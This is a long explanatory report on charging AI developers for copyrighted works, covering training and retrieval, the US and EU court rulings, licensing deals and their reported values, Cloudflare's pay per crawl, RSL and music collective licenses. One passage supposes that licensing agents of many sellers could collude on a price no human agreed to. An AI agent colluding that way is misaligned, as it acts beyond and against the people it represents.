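# Charging AI developers for the works they use: levies, collective licenses and individual licenses

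## What do AI developers use, and how could they be charged for it?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images and music on request, learn from large collections of existing work. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic gather books, news articles, photographs, songs and computer code, mostly with crawlers, which are programs that automatically collect material from the open web. Much of this material is under copyright, and in most cases the developers neither asked nor paid the rightsholders, the people or companies that hold the copyright, such as authors, publishers and record labels.

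Rightsholders have responded with lawsuits, and some of the larger ones have signed contracts. Three payment models are under discussion. Under an individual license, one rightsholder (or one company with many rights) negotiates directly with one developer. Under collective licensing, a collective management organization (CMO) licenses the works of many rightsholders together, collects the fees and distributes them, as CMOs have long done for music. The third model is set by law, either as a statutory license, which grants everyone permission in return for a set payment, or as a levy, a compulsory charge that goes into a common fund and does not depend on any particular work.

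### Training and retrieval

What a scheme can charge for depends on what the developer does with a work, and developers do two quite different things.

One way AI developers use works is to train models on them. According to a 2025 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the developer copies the work into a dataset, formats it and processes it. In processing, a language model predicts each next fragment of text, or token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve the prediction slightly. The developer keeps the weights and runs the model with them. The model can then answer questions for years without anyone consulting the work again, though the developer may keep the dataset and use it to train the next model.

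The other use is retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web, fetches some pages and gives their text to the model, which writes its answer from them. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag describes asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude about a court ruling on Google's Chrome browser and getting a summary that drew on about a dozen news sources. The model does not generally learn from the fetched pages, as the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, pointed out to the EU's highest court. If someone else asks the same question tomorrow, the system has to find the articles again.

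Retrieval is therefore fairly easy to meter, because each fetch has an address and a time. *Sustainable models* (2025), by the intellectual property firm EIP, describes two ways to charge for fetches. The crawler's operator can report the addresses it visited, which relies on the operator's honesty. Or the website can require payment before it provides the page, a method that Cloudflare, whose infrastructure sits behind around a quarter of all websites, has put into practice. But a web server can detect a crawler's visit but not its purpose, which makes it hard to charge AI developers while letting search engines in for free, as most site owners want to. Charging per visit also doesn't measure how often a page is used, since a developer could pay once, store the page and use it in a thousand answers.

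The only thing anyone can count reliably in training is the input, such as the number of books or tokens. Sag argues that nobody can currently trace how much a given book contributed to a given answer. He puts the marginal value of any single work at approximately zero, which is plausible given the scale of training. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a 100,000-word novel comes to perhaps 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 115 million. A per-use price for training would have to rest on something like data attribution, the methods researchers are developing to estimate the contribution of single works.

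Some of what AI developers already pay is not for copyright in either sense. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for a reliable feed of its users' posts, although Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts and, on Sag's reading, could not sue over them. A developer may want such a feed even where the law lets it copy for free.

### Who decides, and what the payment depends on

Arguments about payment often confuse two choices: who decides whether a developer may use a work, and how the price is set. The decision can rest with the rightsholder, with a CMO on behalf of its members, or with the law. The price can rise with each use, with each work, with the size of the repertoire on offer or with the developer's revenue. The two choices are largely independent, so payment models combine them in many ways.

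| Who decides | Price per use | Price per work | One price for a repertoire | Share of the developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightsholder | Individual license with a toll on each fetch | Individual license at so much per book | Individual license for a publisher's archive | Individual license with a cut of subscription income |
| CMO | Per-use license from a CMO | Fee for each title on a list | Blanket license at a flat fee | Blanket license at a percentage of revenue |
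| The law | Statutory license at a set rate per copy | Statutory license at a set sum per work | Statutory license at a set yearly fee | Levy on revenue |

Under a blanket license, the licensee pays one fee for everything in a catalog, however often they use it. Such licenses can be voluntary for copyright owners. ASCAP, the American society of composers and music publishers, sells blanket licenses for the public performance of its members' songs, and the members chose to join. A license imposed by law can also charge by use instead of a single fee. Since 1909, American law has let anyone record a song that is already on the market without the songwriter's permission if they pay a set sum for every copy, so the songwriter earns more when the recording sells more.

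The extended collective license falls between the second and third rows. A CMO negotiates it for its members, and the law then extends it to rightsholders who never joined, unless they opt out. Levies are also hard to classify, because a levy need not come with permission to use works. A legislature could let developers train without permission and still charge them based on their revenue or the computing power they buy.

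Retrieval can go in any column of the grid, but training fits only the three on the right until somebody can measure how much each work contributes to an output.

### When the law requires payment

AI developers have little reason to buy a license for a use the law already allows, except to get better access or avoid a lawsuit. Rightsholders' bargaining position therefore depends on copyright law, which is unsettled in both the United States and Europe.

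In the United States developers rely on fair use, a defense under which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that the companies' training of language models on books was fair use. The Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson compared the rulings in a panel discussion, Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj's *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026). She said both judges considered the purpose highly transformative, meaning very different from the purpose for which the books were written, and both rejected the claim that authors are entitled to control a market in licenses for training.

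If lost license fees counted as market harm, almost any unlicensed training would look harmful, and each licensing contract a publisher signed would strengthen the next plaintiff's case. Sag notes the paradox that whether licensing is feasible may help determine whether anyone needs a license.

The judges disagreed on two questions. Alsup held that downloading seven million pirated books was not fair use, whatever Anthropic did with them later, while Chhabria did not think that using pirated sources defeated the fair use defense. Chhabria also took seriously the idea that AI-written books could flood the market and crowd out human authors even if no output resembled any particular book, but Alsup dismissed it. Chhabria's ruling was a narrow win for Meta. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that he believed training on protected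 works would generally be illegal and ruled as he did because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

An appeals court has since ruled against a developer, though over a search engine rather than a chatbot. ROSS Intelligence's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To teach it which passages answer which questions, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 training memos. The people who drafted them took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise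 Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

Under the ruling, a developer can infringe through training alone, since ROSS's customers saw only judicial opinions and never the protected text. But the court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, so the reasoning may not extend to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect a quick test of how far the ruling reaches. Judges in California need not follow the Third Circuit, and the ruling may not last. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants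 Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

The European Union has no general fair use defense, but Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rightsholder has opted out. Legislators wrote this exception before ChatGPT existed, and the main European dispute became whether it covers generative AI.

The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on EU law, now has its first generative AI case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. The court's adviser on the case gave his view on November 3, 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them provisionally. He wrote that training involves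 copying and that the exception generally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that one condition besides the opt-out is that a developer may not use plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites.

Szpunar was stricter about retrieval. According to the summary of his opinion in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows how the article tells the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. Facts remain free to use. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles on the open web have silently agreed to their reuse. Like Company may still lose, because its only example was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini had added a pool and its dimensions,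 which the article never mentioned.

Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training as such does not reproduce works, because a model encodes statistical patterns and not the author's expression. If so, rightsholders who opt out would still have no basis to charge for training itself, because an opt-out only restores their right to prohibit copying. The argument is weaker for the dataset than for the weights, since someone has to download the works before a model can be trained on them.

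A court in Munich took the other side in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, the German CMO for music, against OpenAI. OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and could repeat them on request. The court treated the memorized lyrics as copies inside the model, which the mining exception did not excuse. On July 31, 2026, the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, whose software generates songs, in a case about six hits including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without consent. Neither ruling is final. The Suno judgment can still change on appeal, and the German music site laut.de noted in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the OpenAI case was already before a higher court.

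A judgment from the Court of Justice would bind the German judges. But if the Court follows Szpunar and declines to answer the questions about training, they will have to proceed without its guidance, and Europe's two most relevant legal opinions on whether a developer must pay for training will continue to conflict. The position on retrieval is clearer. If the Court follows Szpunar, a publisher with a paywall or a block on bots can charge for access, and any publisher, even one with an open site, can charge for answers that retell its articles closely enough to replace them.

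### How to judge the models

The law leaves legislators much to decide, and five aims bear on their decision: access to works, incentives to create, fairness, cost and consent.

Cooper and colleagues make the first two easier to think about by separating the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Charging for existing works cannot encourage anyone to write them, and it may keep smaller developers from using them. But authors and newspapers who expect no return on new work may produce less or put more of it behind paywalls, and later models would then learn from more dated material. A good scheme would keep existing works open to developers while paying enough to sustain new work, which is hard to do with a single price.

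The fairness of a charging scheme depends on whether the money reaches individual authors or stops at the largest publishers, and on whether start-ups can afford the same works as Google. Exclusive contracts do badly on fairness between developers because they restrict access to material that everyone could once read.

Cost means the expense of finding owners, agreeing on terms and sending out payments. This expense is very high for the open web. In LAION-5B, a public dataset that indexes billions of web images, fewer than one entry in a thousand has any license information. A scheme that promises generous payments can end up spending the money on finding owners.

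Consent is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Each refusal puts a work out of developers' reach, and a statutory license gives them access by removing the right to refuse. Voluntary licensing keeps the right, but the right is of little use to someone who would lose too much by refusing. Under EU guidance, AI developers should therefore make sure that opting out of training does not make a site harder to find through search engines. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel objects that Szpunar's whole opinion relies on publishers being able to bargain with Google, and that no competition authority has ever found that they can.

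## How does individual licensing work, and what has it paid?

OpenAI has announced more individual licenses than any other developer. It licensed part of the archive of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in July 2023. It signed licenses with Axel Springer, Germany's largest publisher, that December and with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, in May 2024.

### What a deal contains

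Before they can settle on a price, the publisher and the developer have to agree on what the developer will do with the material. Smith, general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' American trade group, describes these talks from the publishers' side in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (2025). Publishers already sell reprints, excerpts and adaptations, so they ask about the planned product to compare the developer's offer with what they earn elsewhere. Developers are reluctant to accept strict limits because their field moves fast. Some offer to pay only for "access to" the works, which lets them avoid conceding that they need a copyright license.

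A contract can cover an archive, a live feed or both, and it can allow the developer to train on the material, show it to users or both. *The New York Times* lets Amazon use excerpts from its stories and recipes in products such as Alexa speakers and train on them, according to Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. AP's contract with Google supplies real-time news for the Gemini chatbot. Reddit sells Google access to its API, which lets software fetch posts in bulk, for training. Contracts can also cover characters. In December 2025, Disney licensed more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI for users of the video generator Sora to put in their own clips.

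The price often has a fixed part and a variable part, which depends on usage or some other measure of performance. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* gives several examples. OpenAI agreed to pay Axel Springer a one-time fee for training and a larger fee under an annual license. Microsoft agreed to pay Informa, whose Taylor & Francis division publishes academic books and journals, more than $10 million at the start and further sums through 2027. The chief operating officer of *Time* magazine has said a lot of its AI revenue is variable. Developers also pay in kind. Part of News Corp's compensation comes as credits, and licensors often get access to the developer's tools, as Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* explains.

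A lump sum for training and a recurring fee for everything else suits the two ways developers use works. When the contract ends, a developer that stops paying loses the live feed at once but keeps any model it has already trained, unless the contract provides otherwise. So a publisher that has sold only training rights has little to bargain with at renewal except the articles it has published since. Some publishers try to keep some control over the model through the contract. A license may cap the share of the training material that comes from one rightsholder, or include a right to withdraw, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI state of play for media businesses*.

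### What developers have paid

Most contracts are confidential. The known values come from company accounts, remarks to investors and press reports, which favor the largest deals.

| Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | New and past articles | Over $250 million across several years, partly in credits | Media and the Machine |
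| Reddit and AI developers | Users' posts | $203 million in license fees, reported in February 2024 | Smith |
| Shutterstock and OpenAI, Meta, Apple and others | Images | Over $100 million in the year to June 2024 | Taylor Wessing |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | News articles | $25 million | Media and the Machine |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Academic publications | Over $10 million at the start, then recurring payments through 2027 | Media and the Machine |

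Perplexity, an AI search company, set up a $42.5 million pool for publishers. It also promised them 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a subscription tied to its AI web browser, with shares proportional to how much the browser uses their paywalled articles. CNN, Condé Nast and *The Washington Post* take part, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026).

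These six sums total about $630 million, some of it promised over several years. Anthropic's settlement of the piracy claims in *Bartz* was more than twice that total. No license whose value is public has yet paid as much, which helps explain why publishers sue and negotiate at the same time.

The sums also look small beside what publishers stand to lose. A 2025 Pew Research Center study, cited in Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, found that people clicked on an ordinary search result only 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as without one. Even Cloudflare, which sells publishers tools for charging crawlers and so has every reason to talk the market up, considers licensing unlikely to fully replace the lost income from referrals and advertising (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*).

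Counts of AI licensing deals vary, partly because they cover different kinds of agreement. The British Film Institute counted 79 AI training licenses signed worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Screen Global Production's *BFI outlines nine recommendations for UK screen sector in era of AI* (2025). Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) listed 100 deals between technology platforms and publishers by February 2025, covering 704 news brands. The newest broad count, by the consultancy WPI Economics for the British record labels' association, the BPI, is 274 agreements across the creative industries as of 2026, according to Music Week's *BPI report*. Jurcys and Fenwick give about 280 for April. The rise from 79 to 274 may overstate the growth in training licenses, because the British Film Institute counted only those, while WPI Economics counted commercial AI licensing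 agreements in general.

A narrower list gives a better idea of the trend. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) covers only deals that companies have announced or journalists have reported, and listed 91 by June 2026. It records 12 deals for 2023 and 28 for 2024, and the number dipped in 2025 before recovering in 2026. OpenAI accounts for 24 of the 91, and Anthropic had announced none. News publishers are the sellers in 48. Deals that give the developer live access to material or require it to credit the source rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, even though the total fell that year. This fits the legal position. Two California judges have found training on books to be fair use, but a developer that wants current news still needs access to it, which publishers can restrict with a paywall.

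Some of these contracts may not be copyright licenses. A skeptical essay on the blog posth argues that most are access deals or commercial partnerships, and that developers' budgets leave little room for meaningful payments per work. Reema Selhi made a similar point in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that Perplexity's agreement with the picture agency Getty bought access to high-quality images and their metadata, which is not the same as a license that benefits rights holders. The difference matters to courts as well as photographers, because paying for convenient access does not show that a developer would pay for permission to use the works.

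### Charging by the page

Negotiating a contract costs too much for a small website, and no AI company is likely to start talks with one. Per-use charging is an attempt to replace the negotiation with a posted price. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out how its version works:

1. The developer registers its crawler with Cloudflare and signs every request with a cryptographic key, so that no other bot can pose as that crawler and run up its bill.
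2. The crawler requests a page. The site's owner has already chosen whether to let this crawler in for free, charge it or block it.
3. If the owner charges, Cloudflare sends back a price in place of the page, along with the code 402, "Payment Required", a little-used part of the web's basic protocol.
4. The crawler either repeats the request and accepts the price, or goes without the page. To save a step, it can name the most it will pay in its first request. If the owner's price is no higher than that, the crawler gets the page immediately and pays the owner's price.
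5. Cloudflare records each paid delivery, bills the developer and passes the money on to the site's owner.

When the system launched in July 2025, site owners could set only one price per request for their whole site, so a crawler paid the same for a year-long investigation as for a weather report. Owners could exempt particular crawlers from the charge, for instance after signing a separate contract with the developer. If a crawler had no billing account, the system refused its request and returned the price.

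The larger weakness was charging per visit, because the number of visits is a poor measure of use. According to Conroy, more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore started moving from payment per crawl to payment per use, with two AI search companies as partners. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. You.com lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, buy a single premium item on demand. Cloudflare calls the arrangement an experiment. Payment per use also relies on the AI company's own records of its answers.

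Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets site owners post licensing terms without going through a gatekeeper. It builds on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should stay away from. An owner can use that file only to allow or refuse crawling. According to the RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 0.9 Specification* (2025), RSL adds a pointer to a second file, in a standard format, that lists the permitted uses, the prohibited uses and the payment. An owner can offer a work for free, in return for credit, by subscription, or for a fee per crawl or per inference, meaning each time a model uses the work in an answer. Version 1.0 came out in December 2025, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025). The RSL Collective also plans to negotiate for its members and distribute royalties, much as ASCAP does for songwriters.

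RSL by itself does not stop a crawler that ignores it. The UBC Wiki says that crawlers read the terms and "theoretically" comply. Publishers have also been slow to adopt RSL. *RSL — License* shows that a tracker by the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, found the RSL pointer in the robots.txt files of 2 out of 502 publishers, *Bild* and *The Guardian*.

None of the largest developers is among the buyers that Cloudflare has named. Its two posts on the first anniversary of pay per crawl give no figure for what publishers have earned, though Cloudflare would have had reason to publicize a successful start. In November 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honor a common robots.txt signal for opting out of training, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. Site owners can use the signal to refuse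 training, but not to set a price for it.

Google is the hardest developer to charge because it uses the same crawler for search and AI. An owner who demands payment from that crawler risks disappearing from Google's search results, and Google accounts for about 88% of the referrals that websites receive, according to Weiss and colleagues. The Next Web (2026) notes that Microsoft's and Apple's crawlers pose the same problem. A shared opt-out would ease the problem for training if the companies honor it, but it would not give owners a way to charge for retrieval.

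Some publishers are working on common terms before they negotiate again. The BBC, Sky News, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph* have formed a coalition called SPUR to develop shared technical standards and licensing frameworks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026).

### Two proposals to make bargaining work

Individual bargaining breaks down because rightsholders often can't show that a developer needs their permission, and because negotiating a license costs more than most works are worth. Two recent proposals each address one of these problems.

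In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose that legislators create a new exclusive right to license works for AI training, called a "learnright", alongside the existing rights to copy, distribute and perform a work. They argue that this right is justified because AI systems can process vast amounts of material far faster and more cheaply than people can, and that current policy oddly favors mechanical processing of texts over human engagement with them. Unlike supporters of a levy, they would let the market set the price.

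A learnright would apply to the learning itself, so it would end the argument over whether training copies anything. Developers could no longer cite fair use in response to a publisher's demand. But owners would be no easier to find, and a single work would still be worth close to nothing to a model, so the right would mostly help rightsholders with large catalogs. A country that introduced it alone would also risk losing developers. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed a comparable rule, under which developers would always need a license and models trained abroad would have to comply before entering the British market. It predicted higher licensing income, but warned that some developers might delay their models or withdraw from the country.

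Jurcys and Fenwick propose using AI agents to bring the cost of negotiating licenses close to zero. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's insight that people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs nothing. In their example, a novelist named Alice has an agent that holds all her writing and a set of rules. It might allow non-commercial text mining for free and charge $0.10 for commercial use of a novel. A developer's crawler would have to request the book from Alice's agent. The two programs would compare terms, perhaps exchange counteroffers, and either reach a deal or end the negotiation, all in a fraction of a second and without Alice's involvement.

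The proposal doesn't settle how much a work should earn. At the example's price of ten cents each, a developer could license ten million novels for $1 million, and Alice would earn ten cents. At roughly $3,000 a book, the rate in Anthropic's settlement, the same ten million would cost $30 billion. Cheap negotiation makes either deal possible but doesn't determine which price is right, and a developer that can choose among millions of similar novels will push the price toward ten cents. The scheme also assumes that works are private by default and available only through an agent, which can't do anything about the copies developers already have.

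Jurcys and Fenwick also list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as likely failures among the agents. For instance, the agents of many sellers might settle on a high common price that no human agreed to. Jurcys and Fenwick propose supervising the agents through ordinary law, technical rules built into the agents, and oversight of the whole market. All of this is still a design. The closest working version is a pair of chatbots that the two scholars trained on their own publications, and the chatbots do not charge anyone yet.

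### Does licensing shut out the small?

The main objection to individual licensing is that it works only for rich developers and large rightsholders. The economist Christian Peukert makes this argument most fully. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large content deal takes specialists and capital, and costs much the same whether the buyer is Google or a company of ten people. Contracts may be exclusive, or may give the first buyer early access and discounts. A developer with better data then attracts more users, whose feedback improves its product. Only big publishers and platforms have the leverage and legal staff to negotiate. Peukert expects a market with a few large sellers and a few large buyers, and he would replace private deals with a statutory or collective license open to every developer.

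The UK Government found that most reported deals are between large rightsholders and large developers, and attributed the high cost of each deal to a lack of common standards. The BPI's *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026) says that 77% of respondents to the survey behind its report saw AI licensing as key to future growth, but only 16% were actively exploring it. Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries* says that independent music companies have taken only a limited part in the deals that the report counted. Licensing seems to be a barrier for start-ups too. Suno, the song generator, signed with Warner Music only after it had built its product on unlicensed music. One of its investors has said that he "probably wouldn't have invested" if Suno had made deals with labels at the outset, although he was thinking of the constraints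 as much as the expense.

The argument about exclusivity is weaker. AP has sold to both OpenAI and Google, and so has Reddit. Shutterstock appears in seven of the 91 deals on Media and the Machine's list. These sellers earn more by licensing the same archive several times, and an exclusive buyer would have to outbid all the other buyers combined. Peukert also warns that models go stale without fresh material, and cites an experiment in which personalized news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without new data on what readers clicked. The experiment shows how quickly click histories age, but it is weak evidence of how quickly language models do.

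Sellers reply that a market is already forming and that critics are judging it too early. Smith attributes the current difficulties to uncertainty in a new market, not to anything inherent in licensing at scale. She quotes Marybeth Peters, a former head of the US Copyright Office, who objected in 2005 to declaring that a market can't work when it "has never been given a chance to succeed". Smith argues that a government scheme imposed now could freeze prices and terms before anyone knows which ones are good. She points to new intermediaries such as Created by Humans, which licenses books, and TollBit, which runs a paywall for bots.

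More developers and publishers are signing licenses. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed with publishers in 2025, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. In Britain, the number of book and journal publishers that license to AI developers should almost double in 2026, and the Publishers Association expects them to include every major academic publisher, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*.

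But this growth doesn't answer the objection, because the newcomers are mostly large companies too. Smith limits her claim to professional publishers, excluding the blog posts, reviews and social media threads that make up much of the web. A larger market also might not benefit individual writers and artists, whose share depends on their contracts with publishers. Developers have been willing to pay for well-organized archives and for fresh news from companies with lawyers. For everyone else, the prospects of individual licensing depend mostly on metered access, which could let a start-up buy ten articles without paying for an archive and a small site sell them without a negotiator. The main obstacle is that the largest developers have not agreed to use metered access.

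In March 2026 the British government found too little evidence to intervene in the licensing market yet, according to LexBlog. It is piloting a marketplace for licensed works called the Creative Content Exchange.

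## How do collective management organizations license AI uses?

A collective management organization (CMO) can negotiate with AI developers on behalf of songwriters, photographers and novelists who could not do so alone. Two music CMOs, GEMA in Germany and STIM in Sweden, now offer licenses for generative AI. Each step of a CMO's work changes when the customer is an AI company.

### From mandate to payment

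A CMO needs a mandate from its members to license particular rights, such as public performance or copying. A songwriter who joined decades ago to collect money from radio stations never considered AI training. In May 2026, STIM's members decided to create a separate category of rights for AI (STIM, 2026). The board wanted members to have choice and control, and the separate category lets a songwriter treat AI differently from radio or concerts.

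The CMO then sets a tariff, or price list. GEMA introduced its licensing model for generative AI in September 2024, before any other CMO in the world, according to GEMA's *Two components*. It asks AI companies for 30% of the net income from their model or service, including subscription fees. Because some services earn little or nothing, GEMA also sets a minimum royalty based on how much music the service generates. A second charge applies when somebody later uses the generated music, for instance as background music or on a streaming platform. For these uses GEMA wants at least as much as rightsholders would receive for songs written by people.

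GEMA charges any provider that operates in Germany, wherever it trained its model. Otherwise a developer could avoid the fee by training in a country where the copying is free. GEMA justifies this by arguing that the training songs remain embedded in the model. The Munich court accepted this for the lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized, but if Bonadio is right that a model encodes only statistical patterns, the justification fails for most songs. The 30% may not be all a developer owes. GEMA represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, so a developer that trains on recordings also needs the record labels' permission.

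STIM's *License for AI services* requires AI companies to list the permitted uses of generated music in their own terms and prohibit all others. The basic license does not let them pass on rights for large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film, which need a separate agreement each time. STIM's members already sell their own music in these markets. Any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can get the license, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.

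The licensee then reports what it has used. A radio station can provide a list of the songs it played, but a school that photocopies textbooks all year has no such list. The Swedish legal scholar Johan Axhamn (2025) writes in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* that Nordic schools often paid CMOs a lump sum, and that the only data on what they copied were rough statistics from a few schools. Training poses a similar problem, because a developer can list the works in its dataset but not how much each one influenced the model.

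STIM tries to do better for the music that the model generates, by requiring each licensee to analyze it with data attribution software from a provider that STIM has approved, preferably Sureel. STIM's rules allow for cases in which the software cannot trace an output to the works behind it, although CISAC described the technology in its announcement as able to do so for each output.

Those rules govern distribution, the last step. STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the license, regardless of popularity. If a licensee paid €100,000 to train on 20,000 songs, each song would earn €5. STIM distributes the money for generated music according to the attribution results. When attribution gives no reliable basis for this, STIM considers how the AI service used the works in its training data. This fallback is close to what CMOs did for photocopying, so the more often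 attribution fails, the more the new license resembles the old ones.

### Who has signed?

STIM's first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. CISAC called the contract, signed in 2025, the first between a music rights society and an AI company. STIM launched the license with two startups and a limited repertoire to test the terms on a small scale. The license is evidence that the steps can work together, but not that a large developer would accept them.

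GEMA has had less success. If CISAC is right that STIM was the first to sign a licensee, GEMA had offered its license for about a year without finding a buyer when STIM signed Songfox. During that year, GEMA sued OpenAI and Suno. Its Danish counterpart Koda also sued Suno in November 2025, over songs including Aqua's "Barbie Girl". According to GESAC (2026), which represents 32 European authors' societies, the major global AI services operating in Europe still refuse to cooperate with authors and do not pay them properly.

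The Copyright Clearance Center, the main American CMO for text, already sold companies an annual license that let employees copy and share articles when it added AI uses in July 2024. Companies can now also use licensed articles in their internal AI systems, but the license does not cover training a public chatbot. The Copyright Clearance Center had an advantage over GEMA because its customers were used to paying for copies and it only had to extend a contract they had already signed.

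### Setting prices together in the United States

A CMO's tariff is a price that its members charge together, which is a problem under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from fixing prices, and novelists, newspapers and songwriters compete with one another. If a hundred publishers agreed on what to charge OpenAI, a court could treat them as a cartel, even if none of them had much power alone.

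In 1979, in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS*, the Supreme Court declined to treat music societies' blanket licenses as automatically illegal under antitrust law. It reasoned that no single composer could sell immediate access to a whole repertoire, and that composers remained free to deal with CBS directly. ASCAP and its rival BMI also operate under settlements with the Department of Justice that date from 1941. They must license anyone who asks and leave members free to sell licenses on their own, and a federal judge sets the fee if the parties cannot agree.

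These safeguards deprive a CMO of its strongest bargaining tool, because ASCAP cannot withhold its songs from a radio station that offers too little. A CMO for AI that adopted the same safeguards would have to license every developer, and its leverage would depend on the judge. If it instead organized a joint refusal to deal with a developer without those safeguards, it would risk an antitrust suit. The RSL Collective, which plans to negotiate for website owners, faces this choice.

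The US Copyright Office addressed antitrust concerns about collective licensing in its May 2025 report on AI training. It noted that courts have not found collective licensing anticompetitive in itself, as long as there are safeguards, such as letting users buy licenses directly from the copyright owner. It still thought more clarity would be valuable and suggested that the Department of Justice provide guidance. For now, the Office preferred to let the voluntary market develop without government intervention. If that market failed for particular kinds of works, it said, legislators could consider a targeted measure such as extended collective licensing.

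### Licensing for people who never joined

An ordinary CMO license covers only the members' works, but a developer that trains on the open web also copies nonmembers' works. Under extended collective licensing, the law extends the CMO's license to those works too. The Nordic countries introduced this system in the early 1960s for radio. As Axhamn recounts, public broadcasters had contracts with the music societies but could not find and pay every nonmember composer, so they played the music anyway. The societies promised to cover any claims from nonmembers, but the broadcasters were still infringing copyright and risked criminal penalties. The broadcasters asked for a compulsory license, which the rightsholders' organizations refused. Legislators instead extended the existing contracts to nonmembers, who could claim payment or opt out.

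When Nordic legislators extended the model to photocopying in schools, they added more protection for outsiders. The CMO had to treat them as well as it treated members, and anyone who could prove how much a school had copied from them could claim individual payment. The laws also provided for mediation if the CMO and the user could not agree.

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive now lets any member state use this model. Sweden and other countries proposed the article after the Court of Justice, in a case about a somewhat similar French law, cast doubt on whether such schemes were compatible with EU law. A country can use the model only in well-defined areas where asking each rightsholder is so impractical that a deal is unlikely, and only for uses on its own territory. It must also provide these safeguards:

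- The CMO must represent enough rightsholders for the kind of work and the right in question.
- All rightsholders must receive equal treatment, including in the terms of the license.
- Non-members must be able to exclude their works at any time, easily and effectively.
- The CMO or the authorities must publicize the license a reasonable time before anyone uses works under it, though nobody has to contact each rightsholder individually.

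Whether AI training qualifies depends on the type of work. GEMA can plausibly claim to represent songwriters in Germany, but it is hard to think of a CMO that represents bloggers, reviewers or people who post holiday photographs. An extended license could therefore cover music, books or news, but probably not the open web as a whole.

Axhamn considers extended collective licensing a fair and balanced way to get permission for training where rightsholders have opted out of the mining exception. But his history of the model also gives a reason for doubt, because legislators who chose it for photocopying stressed that schools and CMOs had to be prepared to reach agreements. An extended license only broadens a contract the parties have already signed, and the largest AI developers have been reluctant to sign.

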